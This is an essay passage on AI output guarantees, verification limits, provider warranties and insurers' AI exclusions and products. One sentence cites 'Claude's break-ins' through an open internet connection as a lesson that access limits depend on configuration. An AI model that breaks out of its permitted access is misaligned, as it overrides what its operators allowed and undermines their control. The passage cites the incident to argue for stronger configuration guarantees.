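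A speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the world model matches the real world. The speaker would rather work directly on identifying threats. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* adds that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and that a verifier would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. A more powerful verifier would not overcome either objection, because both arise from gaps in our knowledge of the world.

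In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter replied that scientists do have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws of physics, and that engineers can design systems that can be verified. The first argument is weak, because nobody can calculate a patient's reaction to a drug from the laws of particle physics. The second is better, because if the pump could measure the drug's strength and stop when it was wrong, the proof would no longer have to assume that the nurse had loaded the right bag.

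Later work tries to make world models easier to verify. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision of future agents that would learn a world model in a form that a verifier can analyze, and correct it as they gain experience. It cites earlier research in which systems learned world models with a measurable error. A guarantee could allow for that error, which partly answers the objection, but a measurement made in familiar situations may not hold in new ones.

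### Narrow guarantees that are feasible now

Guarantees are easiest to give when they don't depend on the model's judgment. For example, a provider can guarantee that a reply will be a form with a date and an amount in the right places, because ordinary software can block any token that would make the form invalid. The guarantee needs exceptions for refusals and for replies cut off by the length limit. It also doesn't ensure that the content is correct, so a dose field could contain fifty milligrams when the right dose is fifteen.

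Limits on access work in a similar way. If an agent has no password for the payroll database and no network connection to it, a cleverly worded request won't give it access. But the limit depends on the security around the agent, as the open internet connection behind Claude's break-ins showed, so a serious guarantee would also have to cover the configuration.

| Guarantee | How to enforce or support it | What can still go wrong |
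|---|---|---|
| The output has a set format | Software blocks invalid tokens | The content is false |
| The answer comes from an approved list | Software blocks everything else | The model picks the wrong item |
| The agent can't reach certain files or networks | Permissions and isolation outside the model | Someone configures them wrongly, or the agent misuses what it can reach |
| The agent can't spend more than $200 | A limit on the payment card | The agent wastes $200 |
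| The same prompt gets the same answer | Fixed model, software and chips, with batch-proof calculations | The model repeats a mistake |
| The error rate on one agreed task is below 1% | About 300 representative trials without an error, repeated after every change | The requests change |

Deployers can add their own limits. The building supplier in the $5 million example could have used a few lines of ordinary code to reject any quote below cost. The model would still have made the mistake, but no customer would have seen the price.

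## Commercial reasons for withholding guarantees, and the view of insurers

Providers could offer some of the missing guarantees despite technical limits. For example, a provider could agree to refund part of a deployer's bill if a fixed version of its model misread more than 1% of invoice totals. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic contain nothing like this, so there must also be commercial reasons for withholding guarantees.

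### Fees and losses

Providers charge mainly by the token, so the price of a request depends on its length and not on what is at stake. A 200-word poem costs about as much as a 200-word quote for building materials.

The building supplier in the earlier example lost $5 million on a $50,000 contract. If every such customer had a 1% chance of that loss each year, covering the losses would cost the provider an average of $50,000 per customer, which is the whole fee. The provider could double its prices, but customers with little at stake might then move to a cheaper competitor, leaving it with those who have the most to lose, a problem economists call adverse selection. Carrier Management (2025) describes the same pattern in a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, in which the companies most eager to buy AI cover were heavy users and those that had already had serious AI incidents.

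The provider also has little control over how much an error costs. The deployer decides whether an employee reads a price quote before it goes out and whether its software rejects prices below cost.

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the providers by arguing that companies that can't price their own exposure can't be expected to take on their customers' as well. This argument is most convincing for very large losses. Anthropic could easily pay a $5 million claim, since it has $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), though it has also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power.

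The size of the losses explains why a provider wants a liability cap, but not why it offers no small refund for missing an agreed accuracy standard, since that refund could never exceed the customer's bill.

### Freedom to change the model

A provider that promises a fixed standard has to test every update against it. If 10,000 deployers each had a guarantee of less than 1% error on their own task, and testing each guarantee took about 300 trials, every update would require about three million trials.

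An update that improves the model for most customers may make it worse for a few. Guarantees could let those customers delay the update or collect refunds. The provider could keep the old version running for them, as OpenAI does for a limited time with the fixed snapshots in its Scale Tier, but old versions take up chips that newer models could use.

### One defect and many customers

Suppose 1,000 deployers each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because of a model's error. Their combined losses will average $10 million a year, but the cost of insuring them depends on whether the errors happen independently.

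If the 1,000 deployers' losses are independent, a fund of $20 million could pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years, because more than 20 deployers are very unlikely to have a loss in the same year. If all 1,000 instead use the same model and the only danger is a defect that hits all of them, nobody loses anything in 99 years out of 100, but in the other year the fund needs $1 billion. The table assumes that investors want 8% a year for keeping their money available.

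| | Independent errors | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the fund needs | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of that money | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| Yearly premium per deployer | $11,600 | $90,000 |

Adding customers spreads the risk only when errors are independent. Another 1,000 deployers on the same model would double the worst loss to $2 billion. A provider would therefore be a poor insurer of its own customers, since they all use its models. An ordinary insurer can at least pool this risk with unrelated ones, such as house fires and car crashes.

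Real defects are rarely this extreme. Claude's routing fault in August 2025 affected only some requests, and many deployers have checks that would stop some errors from causing a loss. But a single cause can still harm many parties. CSIS points to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update to one company's security software disabled millions of computers. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI alerted more than 100 organizations to unauthorized activity linked to its models.

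### Warranties as signals

A guarantee can be good for business. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), the economist Sanford Grossman analyzed how a warranty can reveal quality that buyers can't see.

Suppose two providers consider promising buyers $50 for every invoice total their models get wrong. One model makes a mistake on one invoice in 10,000 and the other on one in 1,000. For every 1,000 invoices, the promise would cost the better provider $5 and the worse one $50. The better provider can add $5 to its price and offer the guarantee, and the worse one can't match that offer without losing money. Buyers can then tell which model is more accurate. In a larger market, the second-best provider would want to distinguish itself from the third, and so on, until buyers took the lack of a warranty as a sign of the worst quality.

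No major provider offers a general accuracy warranty, even though independent tests find large differences between models. Sellers of better products can use warranties to signal quality, but only if both sides can easily agree on whether the product failed. This is simple for an invoice total and hard for a legal summary. Warranties also work less well as a signal if the buyer's own behavior affects the loss.

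A guarantee can make buyers careless, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose a model misreads 1% of invoices, each mistake costs the deployer $500, and a person can check an invoice for $1 and catch 90% of the mistakes. Without a guarantee, an unchecked invoice costs the deployer $5 on average and a checked one costs $1.50, including the check, so the deployer checks. If the provider covers the whole loss, the deployer saves $1 by not checking, and the provider's expected payment per invoice rises from $0.50 to $5.

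Partial cover would avoid this. If the provider paid 75% of each loss, an unchecked invoice would cost the deployer $1.25 on average and a checked one about $1.13, so checking would still be worthwhile. Moral hazard is therefore a good reason to limit a guarantee but a weaker reason to withhold one entirely.

All the main providers withhold accuracy warranties, so the lack of one is almost no evidence about which model is better. The practice does suggest that no provider expects a warranty to win enough business to justify its cost. Customers' weak bargaining position may be part of the reason, since a provider has little reason to offer a guarantee if customers will buy without one. According to CSIS, large deployers often accept liability terms from the leading AI companies that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few companies to choose from, though CSIS gives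 no figures for this.

### Why copyright is different

The copyright indemnities are a good test of this explanation because providers accept a potentially large liability under them. They also spread much as the signaling theory predicts. Microsoft announced one for its Copilot products in September 2023, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced their own before the end of the year.

Covering copyright claims avoids several of the problems of guaranteeing accuracy. A provider pays only after a third party makes a claim, and a court or settlement fixes the amount, so a customer can't collect just by being dissatisfied with an answer. Customers also can't do much to prevent infringement, since they don't know what is in the training data. The provider chose that data and runs the filters that block copied text. Where the customer's conduct does matter, exclusions can deny cover, for example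 to a customer who switched off a filter.

The indemnity may also add little to a provider's existing risk. The best-known copyright cases, such as the authors' suit that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, were against AI companies, not their customers. A provider has to defend how it trained its models in any case, and promising to defend customers removes an obstacle to selling to them.

Correlated loss is a weaker explanation for withholding guarantees. A ruling that a provider trained its model illegally could lead to claims against thousands of customers at once, yet providers offer uncapped indemnities for such claims. They will evidently accept a correlated risk if they think the claims are unlikely, or if they would have to fight the same case anyway.

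Standard indemnities don't cover defamation, even though, as with copyright, a third party sues and a court decides. One likely reason is that a filter can compare an output with known texts but can't check whether every statement about a person is true. Customers can often check such statements before publishing them, so the provider also has more reason to worry about customers being careless.

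### Insurers' exclusions

Insurers provide useful outside evidence because they make money by taking on other people's risks, and most have no AI model to defend.

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude claims over companies' use of AI. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* summarizes the report. WR Berkley's exclusion applied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so an accusation alone could leave a customer without cover. AIG told an Illinois regulator that events leading to claims would "likely increase over time", but said it had no plans to use its exclusion. Asking for permission took little effort, and having it would let AIG use the exclusion later.

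Standard wording soon made exclusions easier to adopt. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy language for much of the American market, made available three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes the coverage they remove.

| Form | Claims it excludes if they arise from generative AI |
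|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products sold or work completed |

These forms would make little difference to the building supplier. General liability policies don't usually cover a purely financial loss from a wrong price, so the supplier probably wasn't covered for one even without the forms.

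*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, counted 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions in state filings up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025.

A filing allows an insurer to use a form, and one insurer can create many records by filing in many states, so this count doesn't measure how many policies contain the exclusion. The headline of a later article, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026), therefore goes further than the count supports. A lawyer quoted by Jergler said in July that insurers were still deciding how broadly to exclude AI. CSIS cites a report that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April.

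CSIS also cites a chart of 14 AI risks and eight types of insurance, in which 90 of the 112 combinations are marked as excluded. That number sounds worse than it is, because most combinations in such a chart would be excluded for almost any technology. Privacy insurance, for example, doesn't cover physical injuries, whether or not AI caused them.

### Cover for the providers

The providers have trouble buying enough insurance for themselves. Criddle and Harris (2025), in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. One person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower, but all their sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential claims. OpenAI had considered setting money aside to insure itself.

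Even $300 million is only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the insurance broker that helped OpenAI, told Criddle and Harris that insurers can't afford "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" from one provider's mistake.

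Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing warns that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies list unlikely dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely a severe incident is.

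Governments have sometimes made correlated risks insurable by covering the largest losses. The United States has done this for nuclear power since 1957. CSIS describes a proposal for AI in which private insurance would cover about the first $500 million, an industry fund would pay the next tens of billions, and the government would cover losses beyond that. Unlike a nuclear accident, which happens at one known site, a defective model could cause losses at thousands of companies, and officials would have to decide which losses counted.

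### A high risk or an unknown one

An insurer may exclude a risk because it expects many claims or because it can't tell how many to expect. Young drivers have a lot of accidents, but insurers know roughly how many, so they still sell the policy at a higher price.

Suppose an insurer thinks a deployer's chance of a $1 million claim is somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100 per year. The fair premium could be anything from $100 to $10,000. If the insurer charges $100, it may lose a lot of money. If it charges $10,000, careful deployers will refuse and only careless ones will buy. The insurer may prefer not to sell, even if the true risk is low.

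Most of the evidence suggests insurers can't yet price AI risk. Most answers to a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market reflected "views and opinions rather than data", according to the organizers, whom CSIS quotes. An executive at the insurer Mosaic, which declines to cover the risks of large language models, called AI outputs "too much of a black box", PYMNTS reports. The size of a typical claim is also uncertain, since known losses range from C$812 for Air Canada to $1.5 billion for Anthropic.

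*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the insurance industry's think tank, the Geneva Association, applied a standard nine-part test of whether private companies can insure a risk. According to CSIS, generative AI failed three parts, had difficulty with five and passed one. CSIS gives two inconsistent lists of the failures, but both include the maximum possible loss and the insurer's lack of information about how customers use AI, neither of which implies that claims are frequent.

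Evidence that the risk is high is weaker. CSIS cites data from Testudo, a start-up that sells AI insurance, showing a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. But the number of users also grew enormously in those years, and a lawsuit related to AI need not involve a wrong answer. In October 2026, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date". This is somewhat reassuring about the past, but it is little evidence about the risk of a rare defect that affects all users at once.

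### The case against broad exclusions

Doyle objects that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). His colleague Nick Studer argues that AI often changes a risk that insurers already cover, and that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. For example, a builder might use AI for one calculation in an otherwise conventional project. If a wall later collapses, the builder and the insurer could spend years arguing about whether the claim arose from AI. Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover available, but the example shows that the problem is real.

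According to CSIS's summary of their argument, the legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect worries about the insurability of AI to prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already pay some AI claims and that a separate market will develop, as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an opinion piece on the OECD's AI site, argues that insurers should demand good risk management instead of excluding AI, and cites cyber insurance as a model. But according to CSIS, a study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. CSIS recommends that licensed bodies verify AI systems for insurers, an idea developed by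 Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored CSIS's research.

### Insurers that cover AI errors

Some insurers already sell cover for AI errors. CSIS describes several products.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed accuracy or error rate | The parties must define the use and the measure in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, invented facts, other inaccuracies and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
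| AIUC | Risks from AI agents | Up to $50 million; the customer must pass certification, with outside tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Aimed at medium and large companies |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | Only for companies with their own generative models |

Munich Re's product, offered since 2018, comes closest to the accuracy guarantee that foundation model providers don't give. It shows that an insurer can price some AI errors once the task, the measure and the required score are clear. The insurer then pays only for errors in that one use, not for whatever a customer might do with a general model.

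Testudo's chief executive told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour, based on high-level facts about the customer's business, application and model provider. An hour is too short to test the customer's product properly, so a quick quote shows that Testudo is willing to take the risk but not that it has measured the risk well.

A $25 million limit would be more than enough for the building supplier's $5 million loss, if the policy covered that kind of error. It would cover little of the loss for a provider facing a claim as large as Anthropic's settlement. AXA XL's condition is a problem for the many deployers that build on someone else's model, because neither they nor their insurer can inspect the model or stop the provider from changing it.
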